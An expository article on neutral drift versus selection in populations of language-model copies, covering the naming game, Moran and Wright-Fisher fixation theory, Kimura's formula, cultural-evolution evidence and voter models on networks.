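# Neutral drift and arbitrary shared behaviour in populations of AI copies

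## What drift is and why copies of a model are exposed to it

Neutral drift occurs when something becomes more or less common in a population purely through luck in copying. Population geneticists developed the idea for gene variants that don't affect survival. Such a variant can still spread to every member of a small population, or vanish from it, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. The same may hold for artificial intelligence. Companies now run many instances of one large language model (LLM) side by side, and these instances read each other's messages, files and code. A label or habit can pass from one instance to the next until the whole group shares it, even if nothing in the model favoured it at first. Researchers are trying to establish when chance decides such outcomes and when a bias in the model does.

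Suppose ten copies of one model work on the same software project. Each regularly has to name the file that lists the contents of a data folder, and "manifest" and "index" would work equally well. Five copies start with one name and five with the other. Occasionally, a copy opens a folder that another copy made and uses the name it finds there from then on.

Suppose six of the ten copies currently use "manifest" and four use "index". There are 90 possible combinations of a copy that looks and a copy whose folder it opens. In 24 of them, an "index" user sees the work of a "manifest" user and switches. In another 24 the reverse happens, and in the remaining 42 both already use the same name. The more common name therefore has no advantage, and the number of "manifest" users is as likely to fall to five as to rise to seven. The same balance holds at every number from one to nine. The number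 keeps drifting until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays because no copy uses the other name any more. If all ten copies end up using "manifest", a second run from the same five-five split could still end with all of them using "index".

### The terms

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it is working from, and its own memory of past exchanges.

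A convention is a shared behaviour that each agent follows because the others do, where another behaviour would have served as well. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates such a problem with two people who want to meet for dinner and can choose between two restaurants. Neither cares which one, as long as the other person is there. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in a recurring situation like this is a convention only if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes. Everyone must also prefer general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. There must be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer in the same way if the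 others followed it. This condition makes a convention arbitrary. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Copies of a language model fit Lewis's common-knowledge condition badly, since they may have no information that a population exists. Philosophers had already loosened his psychological requirements for other reasons. Tyler Burge argued in 1975 that people in an isolated society follow conventions when they speak, even if they believe theirs is the only possible language. For Burge, the language is arbitrary because of the situation and the historical accident that produced the habit, whatever its speakers think. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a similarly undemanding definition for language models, in which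 a convention is the outcome that everyone expects in interactions that allow two or more equivalent actions.

Copies of a model can need conventions even if they count as a single individual. Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that coordination problems arise because each party is ignorant of what the other does, and that a person is not ignorant of their own past behaviour. *Convention for One* (2026) uses everyday cases to dispute the conclusion that an individual needs no conventions. A woman who takes a pill during the night tips over the bottle so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. She could just as well have used an upright bottle to mean "taken" and a tipped one to mean "not taken". Her memory is unreliable, so her earlier and later selves have to coordinate much as two people would. Whether or not this is right about people, copies of a model are usually ignorant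 of what the others do, because one copy has no access to another's context and cannot tell from their identical weights what the other has just read or written.

Drift is change in how common an option is, caused only by the luck of which options agents happen to copy. Selection is any systematic advantage that makes agents more likely to copy one option than another, including a bias in the model. Suppose that every copy adopts "manifest" each time it encounters it, but adopts "index" only nine times in ten. At six against four, the 24 combinations that favour "manifest" still count as 24, while the 24 that favour "index" count as only 21.6. The advantage is slight in any one event, but it always favours "manifest".

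Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, applies this pair of concepts from genetics to populations of language models and calls the neutral case "memetic drift". Both forces can act at once. Tanaka treats drift separately because it provides a null baseline, as it does in genetics. Researchers first work out how much agreement chance alone would produce, then ask whether something else is at work. Without that baseline, an observer may mistake amplified noise for collective reasoning.

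Fixation is the point at which every agent in the population uses the same option. Lock-in is fixation that resists occasional errors and newcomers. Pure copying provides no such resistance. If a fresh copy that writes "index" replaces one of the ten "manifest" users, the shares start drifting again from nine against one. The newcomer's name will probably disappear, but only by chance. If the copies lose time whenever their names differ, the lone "index" user does better by switching and the other nine do not, so the population resists the change. O'Connor (2021), in *Measuring Conventionality*, describes the stability of a convention by the share of the population that has to deviate before the rest follows. In the simplest coordination game, with two equally rewarding options and agents who imitate whoever does well, that share is just over one half.

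### The naming game

Most of the experiments use the naming game, in which paired agents repeatedly pick a name from a list and try to match. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a version with people recruited on the web. Two players at a time saw a picture of a face and proposed a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the design to copies of a language model, with letters of the alphabet as the names.

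1. A program draws two agents at random from a population of N.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the list of permitted names in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its own most recent interactions. The number of interactions that the record can hold is the memory length, H, which is five in the standard set-up. At the start the record is empty.
3. Both agents pick a name, neither seeing the other's pick.
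4. The program compares the picks. Both agents gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch.
5. Each agent's record gains an entry with its own pick, its partner's pick and the result. Once the record is full, the oldest entry drops out. The program then draws a new pair.

One round consists of N such interactions, so an agent plays the same average number of times per round whether the group has ten agents or a thousand.

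The prompt describes a game between two players. It does not mention the population or offer any reward for agreement across it. If one name takes over, this is a by-product of many separate attempts to match one partner, and the incentive to match does not guarantee it. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply that an agent that always kept the first name it matched on would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs first match on different names. For one name to take over, some agents have to give up a name that has already worked for them.

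The game differs from the copying of genes because its reward helps whichever name is already ahead. But the reward does not favour any particular name, so it does not determine which one gets ahead in the first place. Tanaka uses a variant without rewards, in which one agent speaks and another records what it hears.

### What copies share and where they differ

When a language model produces a name, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable piece. Flint Ashery and colleagues built each population from a single model and kept the temperature above zero, as is common in deployed systems, so that two copies with the same record could still pick different names.

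If this randomness is switched off and all ten copies get the same prompt, they will all write the same name. They agree before any of them has seen another's work, so drift has played no part. Differences in context can make the outcome depend on chance again. If one copy happens to have read a different folder, or sees the list of names in a different order, its most probable answer may change. In the naming game, random pairing adds to these differences by giving each agent its own history, but only once there is some variety to pass on. With sampling off and the list always in the same order, every pair matches on its first attempt, and every record fills up with the same name. Drift therefore requires variation in the random draw, the context, or both.

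Sampling also matters because an agent that is evenly divided between two names has to say one of them, and the listener takes that one as evidence. This is central to Tanaka's account. Suppose that a listener, also evenly divided, moves a fifth of the way towards whatever it hears. After hearing "manifest" once, it will say "manifest" 60 per cent of the time, so its next utterance is more likely to push a third agent in the same direction. If the agents could transmit their full probabilities, the listener would hear "half and half" and stay where it was, and a population that began evenly divided would remain so indefinitely.

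What copies share is any bias in the weights. Ten people who name files bring ten sets of habits, some of which lean towards "manifest" and some towards "index", and in a large group these leanings partly cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, set out the corresponding argument for numerical estimates. If people's errors are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the group's mean error is that of one person divided by N, and it vanishes as the group grows. Copies of one model do not meet the second condition. In a further paper, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the same two researchers write the error of draw k on question j as

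e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the further error that all its draws share on question j, and u_jk belongs to the single draw. Let A be the variance of c_j across questions and B the average variance of u_jk within a question. The mean of N independent draws then has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. A thousand copies remove nearly all of the noise and none of the shared error.

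This calculation applies to copies that answer separately and whose answers are then averaged. A shared leaning survives that averaging. When copies learn from each other, the leaning also influences every step at which one copy adopts something from another, and because it pushes in the same direction each time, it acts as selection.

### Luck or a hidden bias

Suppose a population has settled on "manifest" and nobody can see why. One explanation is that the model was equally likely to produce any of the names, and chance in the early sampling and pairing carried "manifest" to fixation. The other is that all the copies share a hidden bias, which would have led them to "manifest" however the early sampling and pairing had gone. A single run cannot distinguish the two explanations, because either would produce ten identical file names.

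Repeating the run can show whether luck or a strong shared bias decided which name won. The experimenter keeps the model, prompt, list of names and population size the same, clears every agent's memory, and runs the population many more times. Each run needs new random draws, because reusing the old random numbers would replay the first run. If luck decided the winner, it will differ from run to run, and two equally common names should each win about half the time. If a strong shared bias did, the same name will keep winning.

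*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) builds this test into its definition of a norm. A regularity qualifies only if the system, run many times under similar conditions, settles on different values in different runs. If it always settles on the same value, something is forcing the result. That may be the environment, as when every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the only water source. It may also be interaction. Trading firms that compete on speed all react to each other, yet every such market ends up racing towards the limit of current technology. For human conventions, separate communities with similar conditions can sometimes serve as the repeated runs. The paper cites survey data from more than 300 Indian villages on how landowners and labourers divide a harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with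 similar soil and rainfall.

Lewis asks only that people would keep to the alternative if everyone were already following it. Anagnou and Salge's criterion is stricter because it also requires that a population can reach the alternative from a similar starting point. If a group of copies always arrives at "manifest", although "index" would have held up equally well once established, it has a convention in Lewis's sense but fails the rerun test. The stricter criterion is the useful one for telling luck from bias, because it covers how the population reached its convention as well as what keeps it there.

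In many cases, one name will win more often than the other but not always. O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and proposes measuring it by Shannon entropy, the average amount of information one gains from learning the outcome. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. Two names that win equally often give 1 bit, while a 99 to 1 split gives only 0.08 bits because the same name almost always wins. The measure depends on how one describes the options (ten equally likely letters give 3.3 bits), so it is best suited to comparing populations that choose from the same list.

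The number of reruns limits what the test can detect. If two names are truly equal, the chance that the same one wins all ten runs is 1 in 512, so ten identical results are strong evidence of a bias. A seven-to-three split is not strong evidence, because two equal names would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A repeated winner also does not show where the bias lies. It may be in the first choice of a copy with an empty memory, or only in how copies respond to what they have seen. Different winners across runs do not prove that the model is neutral, because chance can outweigh a weak bias in run after run when the group is small. The same bias may decide nearly every run in a large enough group.

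## Theory of chance fixation in a mixed population

The group size at which a weak bias outweighs luck depends on how strongly luck acts by itself. Population geneticists have two standard models for working this out, the Moran process and the Wright-Fisher model. Both keep the population size N constant and assume a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. The models were built to describe reproduction, which for names and habits is replaced by imitation. An agent's name counts as having offspring whenever another agent adopts it.

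### The Moran process and the Wright-Fisher model

Patrick Moran described his process in 1958, in *Random Processes in Genetics*. He started from a model by Sewall Wright in which a whole generation reproduces at once, and made births and deaths happen one at a time. When the process is applied to imitation, an event begins with two independent random draws of an agent, one for the source and one for the imitator. The imitator then replaces its name with the source's. Sometimes both draws pick the same agent, and nothing changes.

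Suppose that i of the N agents use "manifest" and the rest use "index". The number of "manifest" users rises by one if the source uses "manifest" and the imitator uses "index", which has probability

(i/N) × ((N − i)/N)

The number of copies using "manifest" falls by one if the source uses "index" and the imitator uses "manifest". A fall is as likely as a rise, because both probabilities are products of the same two factors. The ten copies that open each other's folders follow this process, except that no copy opens its own folder. N events make up one round.

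The Wright-Fisher model redraws the whole population at once. Each of the N agents in the new generation picks one agent from the old generation at random and takes its name, and several may pick the same one. If i agents used "manifest" in the old generation, the probability that j agents use it in the new one is binomial:

P(j) = C(N, j) × (i/N)^j × (1 − i/N)^(N − j)

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of N. If six of ten agents use "manifest", the next generation has a chance of about two in three of containing between five and seven users. The chance that all ten use it, so that the word reaches fixation in one step, is about six in a thousand. A company that shut down all its copies every night and let each new copy read one randomly chosen folder from the day before would come close to this model. A group of long-running copies that pick up names from each other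 one at a time is closer to Moran's model.

Ewens (2006), in *Mathematical Population Genetics*, notes that neither Wright nor Ronald Fisher explicitly wrote down the model named after them, although both derived formulas from it. He also admits that the choice of model is largely arbitrary and that nobody expects nature to follow any model closely. These models are useful because they show what random copying does by itself.

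### Why the starting share is the chance of winning

Under neutrality, an option's chance of fixation equals its initial share of the population. The proof requires only the expected share, which is the average share over many reruns from the same starting point.

When i of the N agents use "manifest", a Moran event is as likely to raise that number by one as to lower it by one, so the expected number afterwards is still i. In a Wright-Fisher generation, each of the N new agents uses "manifest" with probability i/N, so the expected number of users is N × i/N = i. In both models, the expected share therefore stays the same over any number of steps.

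The share in any single run does keep moving, and eventually it must stop. From every mixed state there is some chance, however small, that a streak of luck will carry one of the names to fixation within the next N events. The population gets this opportunity over and over again, so the probability that it stays mixed forever is zero. When the run has ended, the share of "manifest" is either 1 or 0. Write π for the probability that "manifest" wins. The expected final share is

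π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0 = π

But the expected share has never changed, so it must still equal the starting share, and π = i/N. (Because a share always lies between 0 and 1, no rare but enormous value can upset the average in the long run.)

Ewens gives another argument that needs no algebra. Once enough time has passed, tracing every agent's name back from source to source leads to a single agent in the starting population. No agent has an advantage, so each starting agent is equally likely to be that ancestor. If six of the ten starting agents used "manifest", the probability that the ancestor used it is six in ten.

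In a group of N, the name of a single newcomer who brings a new one therefore takes over with probability 1/N, or one in a thousand for a group of a thousand. The result also holds for more than two names, because one can group every name except "manifest" as "not manifest". If ten letters are equally common, each therefore has a one in ten chance of taking over.

Language-model agents usually start with an empty record and no name, so their first choices create the starting shares. Suppose that a copy without any history picks "manifest" with probability 0.6. The share after everyone's first choice varies from run to run but averages 0.6. If only neutral copying follows, the group eventually becomes uniform, and "manifest" wins 60 per cent of the runs regardless of group size. Because neutral drift does not, on average, amplify the members' initial preferences, this figure is the benchmark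 for detecting collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' first-move preferences would suggest.

### How long drift takes

Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives the exact average time until one of two names has taken over in the neutral Moran process. For an even start, the formula reduces to

N² × [1/(N/2 + 1) + 1/(N/2 + 2) + … + 1/N]

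events. Ten copies that start five against five need about 65 events, or six and a half rounds. If no copy can open its own folder, no event goes to waste on self-imitation and the figure drops to 58 events. For large N the sum in brackets approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by the N events in a round gives about 0.69N rounds, so a hundred agents take 69 rounds and a thousand take 693.

No one has found a simple exact formula for the Wright-Fisher model. Ewens derives a close approximation by treating the share as a continuous quantity. He writes for diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, so that N individuals have 2N genes. An agent that uses one name at a time is like a haploid organism, which carries one copy. In haploid form, the average time from a starting share p is

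−2N × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

generations, which is about 1.39N from an even start.

One Wright-Fisher generation and one Moran round both involve N acts of copying, but the Moran process reaches fixation in half the time. Moran noticed that his populations lose variety twice as fast as Wright's, and Ewens explains that the difference comes from how unequally agents are imitated. In the Wright-Fisher model, every agent lasts exactly one generation and has one imitator on average, with a variance close to 1. In the Moran process, an agent may drop its name almost immediately or keep it for several rounds and collect more imitators. The average number of imitators before an agent switches is still one, but the variance is 2. When a few agents happen to supply many of the names, the shares change more in each round and reach 0 or 1 sooner.

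Names also disappear much faster than they take over. In a Moran population of a thousand, a single newcomer's name either disappears or takes over after seven and a half rounds on average. That average is low because the name nearly always disappears. It takes over in one run in a thousand, after 999 rounds on average.

The speed of convergence is therefore evidence about whether neutral copying caused it. If a thousand agents start evenly divided between two names and all use the same one within thirty rounds, neutral copying is not a plausible explanation, even if the winning name varies between reruns, because thirty rounds of the Moran process would typically move either name's share only about twelve percentage points from one half.

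### What a small advantage changes

If "manifest" has an advantage, each "manifest" user is r times as likely as each "index" user to serve as the source. In every mixed state, the number of "manifest" users is therefore r times as likely to rise as to fall. A higher chance of being adopted once seen has the same effect as a higher chance of being seen. In the earlier example, where copies adopt "index" only nine times in ten, r is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

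The expected share now grows, so the earlier proof no longer applies, but a similar one does. Ignore the events in which nothing changes. In the remaining ones the number i rises with probability r/(1 + r) and falls with probability 1/(1 + r). The quantity r^(−i) then has a constant expected value:

[r/(1 + r)] × r^(−i−1) + [1/(1 + r)] × r^(−i+1) = r^(−i)

At the end of the run this quantity is r^(−N) if "manifest" has won, and 1 if it has lost. Setting its expected final value equal to its starting value and solving for the probability of winning gives the formula that Chakraborty states for the Moran process:

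π(i) = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N))

As r approaches 1, the formula reduces to i/N. If the group starts evenly split, the odds that the better option reaches fixation are r^(N/2) to 1. Each added agent multiplies these odds by √r, so they grow exponentially with group size.

| Population size | No advantage | r = 1.01 | r = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 51% | 63% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 99.5% |
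| 1,000 | 50% | 99.3% | practically 100% |

*How often the favoured option wins from an even split in the Moran process*

In a group of ten, a name with a one per cent advantage wins only slightly more than half the runs. In a group of a thousand, it loses only about seven runs in every thousand. As the group grows, the outcome depends less on luck and more on small biases, even when each agent behaves in exactly the same way.

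The crossover size is the group size above which a bias, rather than luck, decides the winner. It is roughly inversely proportional to the bias. If the favoured behaviour must win 95 per cent of runs from an even split, the crossover size is about 62 agents for a ten per cent advantage, about 590 for a one per cent advantage, and about 5,900 for a tenth of a per cent. The 95 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but a different one would only rescale these numbers.

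This limits what anyone can learn by rerunning a small population, even thousands of times. In groups of ten, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the one per cent advantage at the usual five per cent significance level requires more than 12,000 runs. In groups of a thousand, there is a 93 per cent chance that all ten of ten runs would settle on the favoured name.

The advantage is far less decisive for a name that starts out rare. A name with r = 1.01 that starts with one user in a population of a thousand takes over about one per cent of the time, which is ten times its neutral chance. When it fails, the reason is usually that its few early users happen to switch before anyone imitates them. A large population settles reliably on the option its members slightly favour only if enough of them use it at the start.

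### Kimura's formula

The geneticist Motoo Kimura found a more general solution that does not depend on the details of the Moran process. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treats the share of a gene as a continuous quantity and needs only two things about it, the mean and the variance of its change per generation at each possible share. For a constant advantage s in a diploid population, the probability of fixation from a starting share p is

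u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

In a haploid population each 4 becomes a 2. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* covers both cases by writing the factor as 2c, with c = 1 for haploid organisms, and uses the formula from an even start as here. These versions assume Wright-Fisher reproduction. Moran populations drift twice as fast, which halves the factor again and gives

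u(p) = (1 − e^(−Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−Ns))

With r = 1 + s and a small s, this is almost identical to the exact Moran formula. The choice of model affects the numbers. For a hundred agents, an even start and a one per cent advantage, the favoured option wins 62 per cent of runs in the Moran process and 73 per cent in the haploid Wright-Fisher model, because the Wright-Fisher model has less noise for the same advantage.

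Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random from one generation to the next and affects the whole population at once. In this case, large groups do not always follow small biases. If the variance of the advantage is more than twice its mean, the better option keeps a real chance of losing however large the population is. With a mean one tenth the size of the variance, his formula gives the better option only a 64 per cent chance of winning from an even start, and adding agents does not improve it. For the variance to pass the threshold when the mean advantage is one per cent, the typical fluctuation would have to exceed 14 percentage points per generation. That is large for a gene, but it seems less far-fetched for copies of a language model that all receive the same prompt, if the wording changes from day to day and sometimes favours one name and sometimes the other.

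### Innovation and turnover

So far no agent has ever introduced a new name, and without new names fixation is permanent. Now suppose that in a fraction u of copying events the imitator comes up with a name that nobody has used before, and that all names are equally good. There are N copying events in a round, so new names arise at a rate of Nu per round. Each has a chance of 1/N of taking over. The rate at which new names take over is

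Nu × 1/N = u

The rate at which a group replaces its common name doesn't depend on the group's size. A larger group produces more new names, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of becoming the common one. If one copying event in a thousand produces a new name, the group replaces its common name about once every thousand rounds.

In a group of ten, a name that eventually wins spreads in about nine rounds, while the wait for the next winner lasts about a thousand. For most of that time the group is uniform and looks settled, although drift alone does not lock the name in. The group may agree for a long time only because innovations are rare. To test for lock-in, an experimenter can introduce deviants and see whether the old name recovers more often than its share of the population would predict.

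Larger populations agree less, although the turnover rate is the same at every population size. Ewens gives an exact expression for how often a Moran population with innovation is completely uniform. At one innovation per thousand copying events, ten agents all use the same name 97 per cent of the time, a hundred agents 60 per cent of the time, and a thousand agents only 0.1 per cent of the time. In the largest group a new name appears about once a round, long before any earlier one could have finished spreading. The value u is then the rate at which innovations become the ancestor of every name in use, though by that time some of their descendants have changed again. Ewens calculates that in such a population the chance of a new name ever being the only one in use falls from one in a thousand to about one in 7,500.

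### From genes to culture

The cancellation of N is the basis of the neutral theory of molecular evolution. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura compared proteins such as haemoglobin across mammals and estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids changes about once in 28 million years. Extending this rate to the whole genome, he calculated that a mammal species replaced one of its DNA building blocks roughly every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that natural selection could make only about one replacement every 300 generations, because each one requires carriers of the old variant to die or leave fewer offspring. Kimura concluded that most replacements must be neutral or nearly so. Drift can make any number of neutral replacements without these deaths or reduced reproduction, and they accumulate at the rate at which new neutral variants arise in each individual.

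Archaeologists and anthropologists adopted the theory because people also copy each other with little regard for merit. Shennan (2008) writes that whom people copy may depend simply on whom they meet. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) simulated a Wright-Fisher population in which each individual copies a random member of the previous generation or, with a small probability, invents something new. They counted how often each variant appeared over a thousand generations. Most variants remained rare, while a few became very common, and no one could have predicted which. The frequencies were close to a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

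Bentley and colleagues found the same pattern in American first names, in the decorations on pottery from a German valley settled around 5300 BC, and in the citations of patents. The 1990 US census sample contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones, which suggests that parents invent girls' names about three and a half times as often as boys' names. From this ratio alone, the researchers used the model to predict that the slope of the power law would be 0.13 steeper for girls. In separate data on baby names, the difference was 0.14. They concluded that many cultural choices are value-neutral.

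Later work weakened that conclusion. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found in *You Name It* that almost wholly deterministic forces govern the rise and fall of a baby name's popularity, much like an infection with a delay, even though the resulting distribution of popularity resembles pure drift. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying did not adequately describe changes in early Neolithic pottery from Central Europe, although Shennan had helped to make the earlier case. The review *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* reports the general objection that several processes other than drift can produce the same distributions.

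A snapshot of how common each option is can therefore fit neutral theory even when the process that produced it was far from neutral. Researchers who study human culture cannot rerun history to check, but those who work with copies of a model can rerun the population and record every act of copying.

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, connected drift to learning. They modelled a chain of Bayesian learners, who combine prior expectations with observed evidence. Each learner hears a limited number of utterances, estimates how often each variant of a word occurs, and then produces utterances for the next learner. Mathematically, this chain is a Wright-Fisher process. The learners' prior expectations act as mutation because they can bring back a variant that the learner did not hear. The neutral version of the model accounts for the S-shaped curve along which new forms replace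 old ones, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction.

The population in this model is the set of utterances that pass from one learner to the next. Drift is stronger when a learner hears ten utterances than when they hear a thousand, because the smaller sample is a much less reliable guide to the language. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) likewise count any unbiased sampling error in acquiring, processing or producing language as drift. For copies of an AI model, drift may therefore depend on the number of examples each copy sees as well as the number of copies.

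### Where AI populations may break the assumptions

Some departures from the models don't matter. *How individuals change language* points out that many copying rules that look different lead to the same distribution of family trees, and the family tree of a name determines which name wins. It therefore makes little difference whether a copy takes up a name from a folder or from a message. Other features of AI populations could change the results considerably.

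The models assume a constant N, but companies start and stop copies as demand changes. Ewens shows that a population whose size changes in a regular cycle drifts like one with a constant size equal to the harmonic mean of the sizes in the cycle, an average that small values dominate. If a population alternates between 1,000 agents in one generation and 10 in the next, its effective population size (the size of the simple mixed population that would drift as fast) is only about 20, because each generation of 1,000 can copy only what the previous 10 used.

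Influence may also be very unequal. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* measures an individual's influence by its number of cultural offspring in the next generation, and drift becomes stronger as the variance of this number grows. Suppose that in each generation of a hundred copies, half take their file name from one shared template, written by a randomly chosen copy in the previous generation, and the other half each pick a source at random. The effective population size is then about four. A bias that would dominate among a hundred independent imitators may have little effect here, because half the copies follow a single copy's choice.

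Innovation is unlikely to be neutral when all the innovators have the same weights. In the model of endless new names, every copying error produces a new name. A language model that departs from the group's name is more likely to fall back on the name its weights favour. Suppose that "index" users slip into "manifest" in two copying events per thousand and "manifest" users slip into "index" in one per thousand, while copying is otherwise fair. By Ewens's formulas for mutation in both directions, the long-run average share of "manifest" is two thirds, whatever the population size. A Wright-Fisher population of ten agents reaches this average by being almost entirely "manifest" about two thirds of the time and almost entirely "index" the rest of the time. With ten thousand agents, the share typically stays within about six points of 67 per cent. Growth therefore makes the outcome predictable,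 as it does when copying is biased, but here the predictable outcome is a mixture of the two names rather than the fixation of one.

The largest difference from the models is in how agents copy. In both models, an agent forgets its own past and adopts one name from one randomly chosen source. Agents in the naming game have a memory and are rewarded for matching, and outside the laboratory a copy may only ever meet a few of the others. Because the reward helps whichever name is ahead, a name's expected share no longer stays constant. The proof that a name's chance of winning equals its starting share therefore fails at its first step, which requires a constant expected share.

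## Theory of networks, memory and coordination rewards

A coding agent may read only its own team's folders, and a coordinating agent may exchange messages with dozens of workers that never contact each other. The voter model is the simplest model of copying under such restrictions. It places agents on a network whose links join those in contact. At each step, a random agent adopts the name that a randomly chosen contact uses. If every agent is in contact with every other, this is how the ten copies picked up file names from each other's folders.

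### Who starts the exchange

In the voter model, the listener picks whom to copy. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) compared it with the invasion process, in which a random agent passes its own name to a random contact. The two rules are equivalent if all agents have the same number of contacts. Otherwise, the agents with more influence under one rule have less under the other.

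Suppose two linked agents, x and y, have k_x and k_y contacts. Under the listener rule, x copies y with probability 1/(N × k_x) per event, because x is drawn with probability 1/N and then picks y with probability 1/k_x. Likewise, y copies x with probability 1/(N × k_y). If y has more contacts, x copies y more often than y copies x, so the expected share of a name can rise or fall even though no name has an advantage.

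A weighted share, which counts each agent as many times as it has contacts, does stay constant on average. A change in x's name then counts k_x times, and k_x × 1/(N × k_x) is 1/N. The same holds for y, so the two directions cancel on every link. The proof for well-mixed populations therefore works with the weighted share in place of the ordinary one, and a name's chance of fixation equals its initial weighted share. An agent's influence, meaning the chance that its initial name takes over, is therefore proportional to its number of contacts.

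Under the speaker rule, x receives y's name with probability 1/(N × k_y). If each agent has weight 1/k, the expected effects of x copying y and y copying x cancel, because the copier's weight times the probability of copying is 1/(N × k_x × k_y) in both directions. An agent's influence is therefore inversely proportional to its number of contacts.

A star with one hub and ten leaves shows how large the difference can be. Each leaf is in contact only with the hub. Under the listener rule the hub counts ten times and each leaf once, so the hub's name wins with probability 10/20, or one half. Under the speaker rule the hub counts only a tenth as much as a leaf, and its chance is

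(1/10) / (10 + 1/10) = 1/101

The hub has so little influence because a leaf speaks in ten of every eleven events, and each time the hub adopts the name that leaf uses. Any given leaf hears from the hub in only one event in 110. Sood and colleagues also considered an intermediate rule, which picks a random link and then a random direction along it. This rule gives every agent the same influence.

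| Rule | Hub's name wins | A given leaf's name wins |
|---|---|---|
| Listener picks whom to copy | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Speaker picks whom to address | 1/101 | 10/101 |
| Random link, random direction | 1/11 | 1/11 |

*Influence in a star with one hub and ten leaves, under neutral copying*

The hub is weak under the speaker rule because it addresses only one leaf at a time. If every speaker addressed all its contacts at once, a hub that alone used "manifest" would win whenever it spoke first, which has probability 1/11. The influence of a coordinating AI agent therefore depends on how it communicates. It resembles the hub under the listener rule if all workers consult its notes, and the hub under the speaker rule if it adopts the wording of whichever worker reported last and rarely writes back.

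This complicates the rerun test. If the hub of the star starts with "manifest" in every run and the leaves start with "index", then under the listener rule "manifest" wins half the runs, even though only one copy in eleven starts with it. An observer who expected the well-mixed result would wrongly infer that the model has a strong bias. Experimenters can avoid this error by randomly assigning names to positions in each run. The weighted share then equals the ordinary share on average, so the well-mixed benchmark applies again.

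### Effective population size on a network

Uneven contacts also change how fast a population drifts. Sood and colleagues found that the process has two stages. Within a round or so under the listener rule, the share of "manifest" becomes about the same among agents with many contacts as among agents with few. From then on the network drifts like a well-mixed population of a different size. If the contacts of well-connected agents are no better connected than anyone else's, that effective population size is

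N_eff = N × (mean of k)² / (mean of k²)

It equals N if everyone has the same number of contacts and falls as the numbers become more unequal.

Suppose a population has ten coordinators and 990 workers. Each worker is in contact with all ten coordinators but no other workers, and coordinators are in contact only with workers. For two groups of sizes a and b linked this way, Sood and colleagues derive an effective size of 4ab/(a + b), which here is about 40. Starting from an even split, the thousand agents reach fixation in about 27 rounds, compared with 693 in a well-mixed population, because everything the workers pick up comes from the same ten coordinators.

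Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, extends the result to a small advantage. Kimura's formula still gives the chance of winning once N_eff replaces N and the weighted share replaces the ordinary share. With a one per cent advantage and an even start, the better name wins 99.3 per cent of runs among a thousand well-mixed agents, but only 55 per cent in the network of coordinators and workers. Adding workers would not help, because with ten coordinators the effective size, 4ab/(a + b), stays below 40 however large b becomes, and a one per cent bias needs an effective size of about 590 to win 95 per cent of runs. If all the copies in a system learn from a handful, the outcome can therefore remain largely a matter of luck no matter how many copies there are.

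The speaker rule has the opposite effect. The same method gives an effective size of about 97,000 for the same network. Each coordinator hears from 99 workers per round, so it seldom keeps a name long enough to pass it on, while a worker hears from a coordinator only once in 99 rounds. Drift alone would need about 67,000 rounds to make the group uniform, so even a very small bias has plenty of time to affect the outcome.

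In many networks, a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. Sood and colleagues studied networks in which the number of agents with k contacts falls off as a power of k. If the exponent is 2.5, the effective size under the listener rule grows only as N^(2/3), so a network a thousand times larger drifts a hundred times more slowly. One of their simulated networks of this kind, with 200,000 agents, reached consensus after 1,742 rounds. A well-mixed population of that size would take about 139,000 rounds from an even start.

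Separate teams also slow agreement. In another simulation, two groups of 10,000 agents began with opposite names. Each agent was in contact with its whole group and with 100 agents in the other. The share of agents using each name became similar in the two groups within about 100 rounds, and the whole population agreed on one name after 6,437 rounds. When each agent has only one contact in the other group, the influence between groups is no stronger than the random variation within each, and their shares change almost independently.

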